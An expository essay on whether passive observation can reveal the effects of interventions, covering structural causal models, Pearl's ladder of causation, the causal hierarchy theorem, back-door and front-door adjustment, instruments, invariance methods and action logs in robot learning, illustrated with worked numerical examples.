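# Whether passive observation can teach the effects of interventions

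## What separates seeing from doing?

Causal inference is the study of what follows from an intervention, such as giving a drug, raising a price or pushing a cup. Ordinary statistical analysis describes how quantities vary together in existing data. In *Causal Inference*, a review of the field's main frameworks, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note that causal inference requires additional assumptions. A learner that can act may need fewer of them because it can try things out. A learner that only watches has to infer what would happen if it acted, and whether it can do so is an old question in philosophy and statistics and a newer one in machine learning.

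The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits to a 1969 paper by Richard Jeffrey, is a barometer. When the air pressure over a region drops, the barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. Someone who watches the needle can forecast the storm quite well, but forcing the needle down doesn't change the weather.

### Models, graphs and interventions

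To state the difference exactly, one needs a description of how each quantity gets its value. A structural causal model is a description of this kind. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, the model has four parts: background variables that it leaves unexplained, the variables it does explain, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the barometer the functions look like this, with each u standing for unobserved background factors:

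- pressure ← u₁
- needle ← f(pressure, u₂)
- storm ← g(pressure, u₃)

The arrow means "gets its value from", so the two sides of a line can't be swapped as they can in an algebraic equation. In the third line, storms depend on pressure, not the other way round.

A causal graph of the same model shows which variables depend directly on which, but not how strongly or in what form. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input, so the graph here is needle ← pressure → storm.

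An intervention on the needle, written do(needle = low), replaces the needle's line with "needle ← low" and leaves the other two lines unchanged. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into the needle. The only such arrow came from pressure, and without it nothing connects the needle to the storm.

An intervention leaves the arrows *out of* the variable in place, so it still changes whatever the variable affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas and the igniter together set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Suppose the knob is at high and someone holds the flame at low by other means. The meat comes out rare, but the knob still points to high, because the intervention affects only what is downstream of the flame.

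All this assumes what Wang and colleagues call autonomy, meaning that changing how one variable gets its value leaves the other functions unchanged. This assumption can fail, for example when a treatment changes how patients behave or report their symptoms, because the function for the outcome then changes too.

With the model in hand, the two quantities at issue are easy to tell apart. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among the cases where x happened to occur. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when something sets x from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. Take some invented numbers. Pressure drops on one day in five, the needle always follows it, and a storm comes on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 5 per cent of the rest. Then:

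- P(storm | needle low) = 0.80, because a low needle means low pressure.
- P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, because the forced needle carries no information about the pressure, and 0.20 is just the overall rate of storms.

An intervention has to come "from outside", but it need not be a human act. A passing lorry that jolts the needle would count, and some human acts would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who freely chooses where to set the dial, but does so after looking at the air pressure. The dial then still correlates with the storm, because pressure still governs its position through the experimenter's choice. If the experimenter had used a randomising device instead, the correlation would have disappeared. Randomised drug trials work on this principle. A coin flip decides who takes the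 drug, so education or health insurance, which normally influence who takes it, no longer do.

### Where false correlations come from

In the barometer example, pressure is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that correlate although neither affects the other. Two variables can also have both a confounder and a real causal link, and their correlation then reflects both. The confounder may make the effect look larger or smaller than it is, or even reverse its apparent sign.

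Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which a drug appears to raise survival but would lower it if everybody took it. A quarter of an imaginary population has natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and none of the others. Physicians prescribe it mainly to patients with hypertension, a symptom found only in resistant people in this population. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. Yet only 25 per cent of the population would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

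Since the drug saves resistant people and no one else, the 74 per cent is the share of resistant people among the patients the physicians chose to treat, while the 25 per cent is their share of the whole population. The physicians give the drug mostly to people it helps, and this good judgement makes their records a poor guide to treating everyone. Anyone who learns by watching experts should expect the same difficulty.

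A correlation can also arise without a common cause. If someone rolls two dice many times, the two numbers are independent. But if they record only the rolls that total seven, every recorded five comes with a two and every six with a one. The first die then predicts the second perfectly, though turning one die over by hand would not change the other. This is selection bias, a false correlation that appears because the variables under study affect which cases are recorded. In general, two independent causes of a common effect become dependent when one looks only at cases with a particular value of that effect. More rolls would not remove the correlation as long as the same rule decides which ones are recorded.

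A causal question can be answered from data only if the effect is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data and the stated assumptions together would determine it uniquely. That is, every model that satisfies the assumptions and reproduces the data must give the same value for P(y | do(x)). Suppose a logbook records only needle readings and storms. In one model that fits these records, hidden pressure drives both. In another, which is physically absurd but fits equally well, the needle causes the storms. The two models predict different effects of forcing the needle, so the logbook alone cannot identify the effect, however many entries it has. If we also assume that no causal path runs from needle to storm, it follows that forcing the needle would not change the rate of storms.

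### Pearl's hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about a system into three levels, which he also called the ladder of causation.

1. Association, or seeing: P(y | x). The needle has fallen. How likely is a storm?
2. Intervention, or doing: P(y | do(x)). If someone forces the needle down, how likely is a storm?
3. Counterfactual, or imagining: the probability that y would have occurred under x, given what in fact occurred. The needle fell and the storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle up?

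People often confuse the upper two levels, interventions and counterfactuals, and Wang and colleagues repeat an example that shows the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of calling heads instead of tails is zero, because either call has the same chance of winning. The counterfactual effect, given that you called heads and lost, is $10,000, because calling tails would have won that toss.

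A learner choosing between actions mostly needs knowledge at the level of intervention, which data from the level of association do not generally provide. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, gives the example of doubling a price. Sales data alone cannot show what would happen, since customers facing the new price may behave quite differently from customers in the past. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, that data from a lower level almost never determine all the answers at a higher one.

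### What "passive" means

Learning can be passive without the data being observational, though discussions of this limit often treat the two as one idea. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) begin from the familiar claim that passive observational data reveal correlations but not causal structure. They then ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments and then run new ones successfully. The reader of such a textbook learns passively, but from the results of experiments rather than from purely observational data.

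Whether a learner is passive is a separate question from whether its data are observational. A learner is passive if it chooses none of the actions in its training data. Data are observational if nothing set a variable from outside while they were being recorded. Someone who studies an old weather log is a passive learner with observational data, while someone who reads the report of a randomised trial is a passive learner with interventional data. An astronomer who decides where to point the telescope is not wholly passive, since the choice affects what gets recorded, but the data remain observational because the choice doesn't affect the stars. A child who flicks a light switch to see what happens is an active learner producing interventional data.

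The standard impossibility arguments are about the data, so they apply to a passive learner only to the extent that its data are observational. But many things people watch, from cookery programmes to football, consist largely of other agents doing things.

Watching people act is not necessarily as informative as reading a trial. Whether an onlooker can treat someone else's action as an experiment depends on what led that person to act. The physicians in the drug example did intervene, but their records were still misleading because they chose whom to treat based on a symptom associated with survival.

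### What there is to learn

"Learning to act by watching" is also ambiguous about what the learner ends up with. It could be at least three different things, and the gas grill can illustrate each of them.

A learner may discover what an action does in a familiar system, for example that turning the heat knob from low to high takes the meat from rare to well done. This is an interventional effect in the strict sense, and questions about confounders and identifiability apply to it directly.

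A passive learner may instead acquire a method for finding effects in a new system. Someone who has watched other people work out unfamiliar appliances might learn to change one control at a time and see what follows. They still wouldn't know how the next appliance works until they applied the method, and then they would no longer be learning passively. Lampinen and colleagues base their formal argument on this distinction between learning a method and applying it. In their set-up, an expert sets each variable of a system in turn, sees what changes, and then uses the findings to reach a goal. The learner trains only on records of such episodes, which cover many systems with different causal structures. When it meets a new system, it must be able to intervene to discover how that system works. Its success is therefore compatible with the limits on observational data.

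Finally, doing requires the skill to carry out an action, such as turning a steak without tearing it. A person can know what turning the steak would achieve and still tear it. Conversely, a system that closely copies an expert's movements may perform well without being able to predict what a different movement would have done. If a robot improves after training on video, that is primarily evidence of skill, and researchers would need a further test to show that it can predict the effects of actions it has not seen.

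### Why machine learning ran into the question

In robotics the question became pressing because training data is scarce. Robots learn most directly from examples that pair sensor readings with motor actions, and these are expensive to record. *HumanScale* (2026) puts the whole public supply at about 20,000 hours, by a generous count. Collecting more by remote control takes a robot, a control rig, a staged scene and a trained operator for the full duration, and even a low-cost station comes to about $20,000. Filming people's everyday activities takes only a camera or headset, and footage already on the web requires no new equipment. One curated collection, HumanNet, holds a million hours of human activity, roughly fifty times the robot total, and more than 800,000 of those hours are first-person footage. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) describes the wider gap between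 web-scale images, text and video and robot action data as several orders of magnitude. It attributes to this gap robotics' failure to match the steady gains with scale that language models have shown.

Internet video is cheaper than data that records actions, but it also leaves information out. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, points out that this video usually lacks the action behind each change on screen. A clip of a hand pushing a cup shows the push mixed with camera movement and background activity, and no accompanying record separates them or gives the force the hand applied. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) concludes that recorded physical experience is abundant, but robotics still lacks a reliable way to turn it into something a robot can learn to act from.

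## Why can observation alone not settle what an intervention will do?

Two models fitted the barometer logbook but disagreed about the effect of forcing the needle. We can reject one of them, in which the needle causes the storms, because it is physically absurd. But the same problem arises when both models are plausible, and then we can't use common sense to choose between them.

### Two models with the same data

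Suppose an observer records once a minute whether each of two lamps, X and Y, is on (1) or off (0). There is also a fair coin, U, that the observer never sees.

- Model A: X ← U, Y ← X. The coin sets X, and Y copies X.
- Model B: X ← U, Y ← U. The coin sets both lamps, and neither lamp affects the other.

Under either model, both lamps are on in half the minutes and both are off in the other half, so P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1. Now suppose someone forces X on. In model A, Y copies X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1. In model B, the intervention replaces only the line for X, and Y still follows the coin, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1/2.

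A longer record doesn't help, because any sequence of n minutes that can occur has probability (1/2)ⁿ under both A and B. An observer who starts out 70 per cent confident in A will still be 70 per cent confident after a million minutes. But if someone forces X on ten times and Y lights up every time, that result was certain under A and had a 1 in 1,024 chance under B. If Y stays dark even once, A is wrong.

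Timing doesn't help either. X might always light up slightly before Y, but the coin could set X first and Y a moment later.

Recording more variables does not necessarily settle the question. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example of two models with three variables. In the first, X is a coin toss, Z copies X, and Y copies Z. In the second, Y is the coin toss, Z copies Y, and X copies Z. Suppose each copy goes wrong one time in ten. The two models then produce data with the same distribution, but forcing X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

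A treatment can also have an effect without any correlation. In another of their examples, half of all patients take a treatment and half of all patients recover, and the two are statistically independent. These records fit a treatment that does nothing, but they also fit one that would help some patients. Suppose each patient has two hidden coin flips. Patients take the treatment exactly when their flips match, and they recover when their first flip is heads. The treatment would also cure anyone whose first flip is tails and second is heads, but those patients never take it because their flips don't match, so the records never show this benefit. If everyone took the treatment, three quarters would recover instead of half.

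### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. They compared a true model with all other models that have the same observed variables. A higher level of Pearl's hierarchy *collapses* to a lower one if every such model that matches the true one at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, for instance, one could fit any model to the observed data and read the correct effects off it. Their causal hierarchy theorem is that the levels almost always stay distinct, in the sense that the true models for which any collapse occurs have measure zero.

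A set of "measure zero" is negligible in a technical sense. A dart thrown at random at a square board has probability zero of landing exactly on the diagonal, although the diagonal contains infinitely many points. Similarly, a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one for which the levels collapse. A smooth distribution is roughly one that doesn't concentrate probability on special cases.

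The word "almost" applies only to the upper step of the hierarchy, from interventions to counterfactuals. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions. Two of the same researchers, Ibeling and Icard (2021), separately state in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that the observed distribution never determines all the interventional ones. Model A is one of the rare models in which experiments settle every counterfactual, since Y always takes the value of X. Yet observation does not settle what the experiments would show, because model B fits the same observations.

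### How the proof works

For the step from observation to intervention, the proof builds a rival to whatever model happens to be true.

Suppose first that in the true model, intervening on one observed variable would change another. The rival model then has a single hidden variable that directly sets every observed variable. The hidden variable has one value for each combination of observations that can occur, and each value is as frequent as its combination is in the data. The rival therefore reproduces the data perfectly, but in it no intervention on one observed variable changes any other. Applying this construction to model A gives model B.

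If the true model has no such effects to remove, we can build a rival by adding one that observation can't reveal. Suppose model B is now the true one, and the rival adds a rule that Y is off whenever the coin is heads and X is off. X is always on when the coin is heads, so the rule never applies unless someone interferes. But if someone forces X off, Y is off every time in the rival, compared with half the time in model B. Ibeling and Icard's proof uses a general version of this trick.

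Both constructions work because the data contain only what each variable did in circumstances that arose without intervention, and an intervention can create circumstances that had never arisen.

A subtler change to a model can alter its counterfactuals without altering the result of any experiment. Suppose half of all patients would survive with or without a drug and the other half would die either way. Now suppose instead that a few patients in the first half would die without the drug and an equal number in the second half would survive without it, so the drug saves the former and kills the latter. The survival rate is still one half with or without the drug, so every experiment comes out as before, but the answer to "would this patient have lived without the drug?" has changed for those patients. Such a change is possible whenever a model has some chance variation to rearrange, as all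 but a negligible set of models do.

### Does a better learner escape?

Training a neural network on observational data does not guarantee that it will learn a system's real mechanisms, even with plenty of data and a network large enough to approximate any function. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) defined a type of structural causal model whose functions are neural networks. They proved that for every structural causal model, there is a neural one that matches it at all three levels of the causal hierarchy. But they also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies to these neural models, so many different networks can reproduce the same observed distribution and still predict different effects of interventions.

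Describing the world in broader terms, such as summarising millions of pixels as a few objects, doesn't avoid the problem either. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to these coarse models, showing that a match with the detailed system at one level of the hierarchy almost never guarantees a match at a higher one.

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2018) argued from the hierarchy that machine learning systems that work only from associations cannot reason about new actions, experiments or causal explanations, however much data they have. He considered the objection that deep learning is more than curve fitting because researchers also try to prevent overfitting, for example by testing a system on data held back from training. He replied that a system stays at the level of association whichever property of the observed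 data it optimises, unless it refers to something outside the data. The lamps illustrate this, since models A and B would do equally well on any number of held-back minutes.

Pearl's argument is sound, but it applies to systems that use only data from the first level and have no causal model, and machine learning need not meet either condition. Xia and colleagues quote a version from one of his books that states both conditions explicitly. The argument doesn't cover a system that learns by acting, and it might not cover one that only watches, if what it watches includes other people's interventions.

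### How far the data narrow things down

The theorem does not make observational data worthless for predicting interventions. Even without any assumptions about which variable affects which, the data put limits on the answer:

P(x,y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x,y) + 1 − P(x)

These limits come from dividing the cases into those where X would have been x anyway and those where it would not. Forcing X to x changes nothing in the first group, so the share of all cases that have both x and y would still have y, and this share is the lower limit. The second group makes up a share 1 − P(x) of all cases, and the data contain no information about how its members would respond. Anywhere from none to all of them could have y, and the upper limit is reached if all of them do.

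For the lamps, P(X=1, Y=1) and P(X=1) are both 1/2, so the probability that Y is on when someone forces X on lies between 1/2 and 1. Model B is at the bottom of this range and model A at the top. The same calculation works for the drug and barometer examples:

| Intervention | How often it happens anyway | Outcome | Range the data allow | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force lamp X on | 50% | Y is on | 50% to 100% | 100% in A, 50% in B |
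| Give everyone the drug | 29% | Survival | 21.5% to 92.5% | 25% |
| Give nobody the drug | 71% | Survival | 22.7% to 51.7% | 40% |
| Force the needle low | 20% | Storm | 16% to 96% | 20% |

The width of the range is 1 − P(x), so it is narrow for actions that nearly always happen and widens as they become rarer. For an action that never occurs in the data, the range is 0 to 100 per cent, so a learner that only watches can't use these limits to predict the effects of new actions.

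The limits are even looser when comparing two actions. Subtracting one row for the drug from the other shows that giving it to everyone, rather than to no one, could lower survival by as much as 30 percentage points or raise it by as much as 70. With a yes-or-no action and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero. But the data can sometimes exclude one direction. For the lamps, the range runs from 0 to 100, so turning X on can't make Y less likely to be on than turning X off would.

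### Are real mechanisms a random draw?

A theorem about "almost all" models could be true and still have little to do with any system that anyone cares about, because the world's mechanisms are not drawn at random from the space of all models. Most things don't affect most other things, yet models in which an effect is exactly absent form a set of measure zero. Ibeling and Icard acknowledge a similar worry, that results of this kind may depend on how one measures the space of models. They add that negligible sets are not all alike, so it is reasonable to ask for further justification before ignoring one.

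For any true mechanism, however simple or physically natural, the proof constructs another that produces the same observations but has different effects under intervention. The step from observation to intervention therefore doesn't rely on "almost all", so this objection isn't serious here.

The rival model may often be far-fetched, as a defender of the objection could answer, but the observations support both models equally, so it is ruled out by a judgement about plausibility. Such judgements can be very good. Bareinboim and colleagues grant that in physics, chemistry and molecular biology, scientists often know the mechanisms quite precisely, and anyone who knows the mechanisms can calculate what an intervention would do. They warn against reading their theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible.

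Part of the objection survives, I think it is fair to say, in a weaker form.

The theorem guarantees that a rival exists, but not that a learner will choose it or that the resulting error will be large. Ibeling and Icard compare their results to the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which no learning method works in general without assumptions about the data. Learning methods still succeed in practice when their built-in preferences happen to suit the problem, and a preference for simple mechanisms might likewise give the right answer about many interventions. But a learner that prefers models with few variables, given only the barometer logbook, would wrongly conclude that the needle causes the storms, because that model does not include the unrecorded pressure.

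### When rival models agree

An intervention's effect can be identifiable even when the true model is not, as long as all the remaining candidate models predict the same effect. Models A and B make different predictions about forcing X, but both predict that X will still follow the coin if Y is forced. If A and B were the only candidates, no experiment would be needed to learn the effect of forcing Y. An experiment would be needed if the candidates also included a model in which the coin sets Y and X copies Y, because X would then follow the forced value of Y instead of the coin.

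*Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions* (2026) applies this test to models that share a causal graph, including any hidden variables. If the models disagree about an intervention, further assumptions can rule out some of them, and the remaining models will probably agree about more interventions.

Two models can share a causal graph and produce the same observational data, yet give different results under an intervention. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a hidden coin sets X, and both the coin and X affect Y. Forcing X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other. The first model has an extra rule that turns Y on whenever X differs from the coin, which happens only under an intervention.

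The assumptions must also connect observations to interventions. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, repeat the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out". Assuming that two variables are independent in the data is not enough by itself to predict what an intervention will do, because that assumption concerns only the first level, observation. The assumption that P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x) connects observation to the second level, intervention. Researchers can test it with a randomised trial, but a passive learner cannot run one.

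Experiments can shrink the set of candidates too. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with all the candidates that fit the observations. Their procedure finds an intervention for which the candidates' predictions differ, carries it out, discards the candidates that predicted wrongly, and repeats. Each intervention has a score that reflects how far it departs from the observed state. The procedure stops when no permitted intervention up to a chosen score can separate the remaining candidates. These may still differ from one another, but if the true model was among the original candidates, they all correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention up to that score.

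Khanzadeh and colleagues also proved a minimum error for learners that only observe. Suppose two candidates fit the data but predict different results for 40 per cent of the permitted interventions. Any learner will be wrong on average about at least 20 per cent of all permitted interventions if the candidate that matches its answers less well is true. Extra data reduce this minimum only when they contain a new combination of inputs. If some combinations never occur without an intervention, part of the error can remain however much data the learner collects.

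One experiment used images of three handwritten digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the correct label depends on whether that digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could get every label right using either shape or colour. Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' labels differed from the shape-based label 26 per cent of the time, exactly the rate a colour-based rule would produce. When one digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3 per cent as the amount of data grew, because the training images included mismatched shapes and colours.

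The researchers then used their procedure to find out what 18 networks were responding to, which took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Whenever the true description of the network was among the candidates, every guarantee held. Three of the networks were built so that no candidate described their inner workings correctly. In every candidate, a certain internal unit selected which digit to read, but changing that unit in these networks did nothing. Because the candidates agreed on this point, testing it would not have helped the procedure choose between them. When the permitted interventions included changes to that unit, 97 per cent of the runs at the largest cost limit ended with a false guarantee. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69 per cent of these.

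## Which assumptions let observation replace an experiment?

Inferring an effect without an experiment requires ruling out rival models by assumption. Several standard ways to do this exist, each suited to a different kind of prior knowledge. If a model that was ruled out is the true one, the inferred effect can be wrong, and often the error can't be detected from the data.

### Adjusting for a measured confounder

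Suppose half of all days are cloudy. People open umbrellas with probability 0.8 under clouds and 0.2 without. The street gets wet with probability 0.9 under clouds and 0.1 without, whatever anyone does with an umbrella. Four in five umbrella days are then cloudy, so:

- P(wet | umbrella) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- P(wet | no umbrella) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Taken as an effect, this gap would mean that umbrellas make streets wet. The remedy is to compare days with the same weather, and then average over the weather as it normally occurs:

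P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here z stands for clouds or no clouds. The street is wet with probability 0.9 under clouds and 0.1 on clear days, with or without umbrellas, so P(wet | do(umbrella)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The sum for do(no umbrella) is the same, so the effect is zero. The calculation differs from the ordinary conditional probability only in that it weights by how often clouds occur overall instead of how often they occur on umbrella days.

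The back-door criterion specifies which variables can serve as z. They must block every back-door path from X to Y, meaning every path that begins with an arrow into X, and X must not affect any of them (Wu and Robeva, 2026, *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*). They need not include every cause of the outcome. In the earlier drug example, resistance to the disease strongly affected survival, but if only hypertension guided the physicians, a record of each patient's hypertension would be enough to recover the true 25 per cent.

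Adjustment fails if a confounder is missing from the record, and Bareinboim and colleagues note that in most real-world settings some relevant factors are not measured. Adjusting for too many variables can also give wrong results. Holding a common effect fixed creates a false correlation, as with the dice that always total seven, and holding fixed an intermediate step between action and outcome hides part of the effect. Adjustment also requires that each action occur in each kind of situation. If nobody ever opened an umbrella on a clear day, the data would contain no value for P(wet | umbrella, clear).

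### The front-door formula

Sometimes the record leaves out the confounder but includes the step through which the action works. In another invented example, half the people who arrive at a house are strangers, who press the doorbell 80 per cent of the time, and half are family, who press it 20 per cent of the time. The wiring is bad, so the bell rings on 90 per cent of presses and on 10 per cent of the occasions when nobody presses. The probability that the dog barks starts at zero and rises by 0.6 if the visitor is a stranger and by 0.4 if the bell rings. An observer records presses, rings and barks, but not who was at the door.

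The dog barks on 84 per cent of the occasions when someone presses and on 16 per cent of the others. Part of that gap exists because strangers press more often. The front-door formula removes this part by working in two stages:

1. Pressing raises the chance of a ring from 10 to 90 per cent. Nothing confounds this step, because the wiring is equally bad for everyone.
2. Ringing and barking do have a confounder, since strangers cause both presses and barks. But the record of presses blocks that path. After adjustment for presses, the dog barks with probability 0.70 when the bell rings and 0.30 when it doesn't.

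Combining the stages gives P(bark | do(press)) = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, and 0.34 for do(no press). Pressing therefore adds 32 percentage points, not 68. In general, with z as the intermediate step:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

The formula can fail if the dog also sees the finger on the button through a glass door. Wu and Robeva prove that the whole effect must pass through the intermediate step, here the bell. If all of the effect bypasses the bell, the formula returns the overall frequency of barking, as if pressing did nothing. The bad wiring also matters, because with a perfect bell, rings and presses would always coincide and the observer could not separate their effects on the barking.

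### What follows from a known graph

Both formulas follow from the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Given a causal graph, the rules specify when one may drop an observation, exchange an action for an observation, or drop an action. Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that no further rules are needed, and Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved the same independently. If the graph makes an effect identifiable, some sequence of these rules turns it into an expression without do(x). If no such sequence exists, identifying the effect from the same data requires an assumption beyond those in the graph.

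So if the causal graph is known, the question of when observation can replace an experiment is settled. Learning the graph is harder, and Wu and Robeva point out that researchers rarely have a complete one.

### Instruments and natural experiments

An instrument shifts the action but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome. In the umbrella example, if nobody recorded the clouds, a shop's umbrella giveaways on randomly chosen days could serve as an instrument. Umbrella use rises from 50 to 70 per cent on giveaway days, but streets are wet on half of the giveaway days and half of the other days. The usual estimate of the action's effect divides the change in the outcome by the change in the action, which here is 0 ÷ 0.2 = 0.

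This works only if the shop ignores the weather forecast when it picks its days, and if the giveaway affects the street only through umbrellas. The second condition would fail if the staff hosed down the pavement before the giveaway. Even when both conditions hold, the graph alone does not make the effect identifiable. That also takes an assumption about the effect's form, such as that the action changes the outcome by the same amount in every case. A weaker assumption is that the giveaway never discourages anyone from using an umbrella, but then the ratio gives the effect only for people who used one because of the giveaway.

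Natural experiments use the same logic with a change that no researcher arranged. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) cites a 1994 study in which the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania, which had not. The comparison misleads if something else changed employment in only one of the two states. In video, the identity of the demonstrator might serve as an instrument if people differ in how they act but objects respond to all of them in the same way.

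### What stays the same across environments

Another approach is to look for relationships that hold everywhere. Suppose the umbrella figures come from town A. In town B, only one day in five is cloudy, and people also open umbrellas as parasols on clear days, with probability 0.6. A cloudy day is equally likely to bring wet streets in both towns.

| What the observer knows | P(wet) in town A | P(wet) in town B |
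|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Umbrellas are open | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| It is cloudy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It is cloudy and umbrellas are open | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Only predictions that use clouds carry over from town to town. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a method. The method tests every set of variables, keeps each set that predicts the outcome in the same way in every environment, and reports the variables common to all the sets kept. In this example, the only such variable is clouds. The observer need not know why the towns differ, but the outcome must respond to its causes in the same way in every town. A street-cleaning lorry in town B would make the method fail, and so, in general, would a hidden confounder that affects the outcome.

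The environments must also differ in the right ways, which Patel (2026) makes precise in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*. With suitable environments, a set of variables passes the test exactly when it contains all the direct causes of the outcome and none of its effects, so the smallest passing set consists of the direct causes. If the towns differed only in the use of parasols, streets would be wet half the time in both. The empty set would then also pass, and the method would report no causes. If cars skid on wet streets equally often in both towns, the set containing clouds and skids also passes, even though skidding is an effect of wet streets.

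The test can also be unreliable in practice because data are finite. In Patel's experiments, two natural designs for the test rejected truly invariant sets 49 and 100 per cent of the time, when the intended rate was 5 per cent.

Video makes this harder because it consists of pixels, with no ready-made variable for "clouds". Invariant risk minimisation tries to learn suitable features from raw data by looking for features on which the same predictor is best in every environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in a simple linear setting, the method succeeds only if there are more environments than features that vary with the environment. For complex data such as images, they expect far fewer environments than such features. In the non-linear case, they constructed a predictor that nearly matches the ideal one on the training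 data but gets almost everything wrong when the misleading correlations reverse.

Montagna and Locatello reach a more optimistic result for variables that are already defined. They prove that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the whole causal graph, however many variables it contains. Their proof assumes that there are no causal loops, hidden common causes or selection bias. It also assumes that the unobserved factors can be recovered from the observed variables and that each of these factors varies across the environments.

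### Restrictions on the mechanism

An observer can sometimes tell cause from effect in a single environment by assuming enough about the form of the mechanism. Suppose X is the roll of a die, and Y is X plus 1 if a coin lands heads and just X if it lands tails. The random part of Y is the same fair coin whatever the roll. If Y were the cause instead, the random part of X would have to change with Y, because X could be 3 or 4 when Y is 4 but must be 1 when Y is 1. An observer who assumes that the randomness is added on and is independent of the cause can therefore reject the reversed model.

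Linear non-Gaussian models use this asymmetry. They assume that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise that does not follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. With Gaussian variables, the asymmetry disappears and either direction fits equally well. Peters and colleagues list two other restrictions that can identify the graph: non-linear mechanisms with added noise, and noise with the same variance for every variable.

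In their basic form, these methods assume that no hidden variable affects both X and Y. They can also give the wrong causal direction if the noise isn't additive. Montagna and Locatello call additive noise a very strong requirement. Their theorem replaces it with a weaker condition but requires the extra environments.

In the extreme case, a learner that already had the right equations, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, would need data only to estimate parameters such as masses and friction.

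### When a log of actions is enough

Logs from robots and simulators record the controller's inputs, its actions and what happened next. They always omit something, which may include the weight of a box the robot pushes. Whether that hidden weight confounds the effect of a push depends on how the controller chose the push.

In a set of boxes that all look alike, half are heavy and half are light, and a gentle push moves only the light ones. A robot that chooses its pushes from camera images alone can't favour either kind, so half of its gentle pushes succeed, the same share as if it were forced to push every box gently. A worker who has lifted each box off camera to feel its weight might instead push the light ones gently and the heavy ones hard. In a log of the worker's pushes, every gentle push succeeds, but forcing a gentle push on every box would still move only half of them.

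The weight is missing from both logs. It is a confounder only in the worker's, because only the worker's choice depended on it.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a paper on world models for robots, prove the general result. Let h be the complete recorded history up to the moment of action, including earlier actions, and let s be the state that follows. Then

P(s | h, a) = P(s | h, do(a))

under four assumptions:

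- The outcome recorded after an action is the one that setting this action from outside would have produced.
- The action has some chance of occurring after that history.
- Intervening on the action changes nothing else about how the system works.
- Given the history, no unrecorded factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. A history that contains everything that guided the choice is enough to ensure this.

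The proof averages over the hidden physics, such as how heavy the box might be. The left side uses the probability of each possibility given the history and the action, and the right side uses its probability given the history alone. If the choice of action depended only on the history and chance, knowing the action adds no information about the box's weight beyond what the history provides, so the two averages are equal. This is back-door adjustment, with the history in the same role as the clouds in the umbrella example.

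The paper describes planned experiments but reports no results, which doesn't matter for the equality because it has a short proof. The equality covers only a single step and an average over hidden conditions, so it does not determine what a different push would have done to a particular box.

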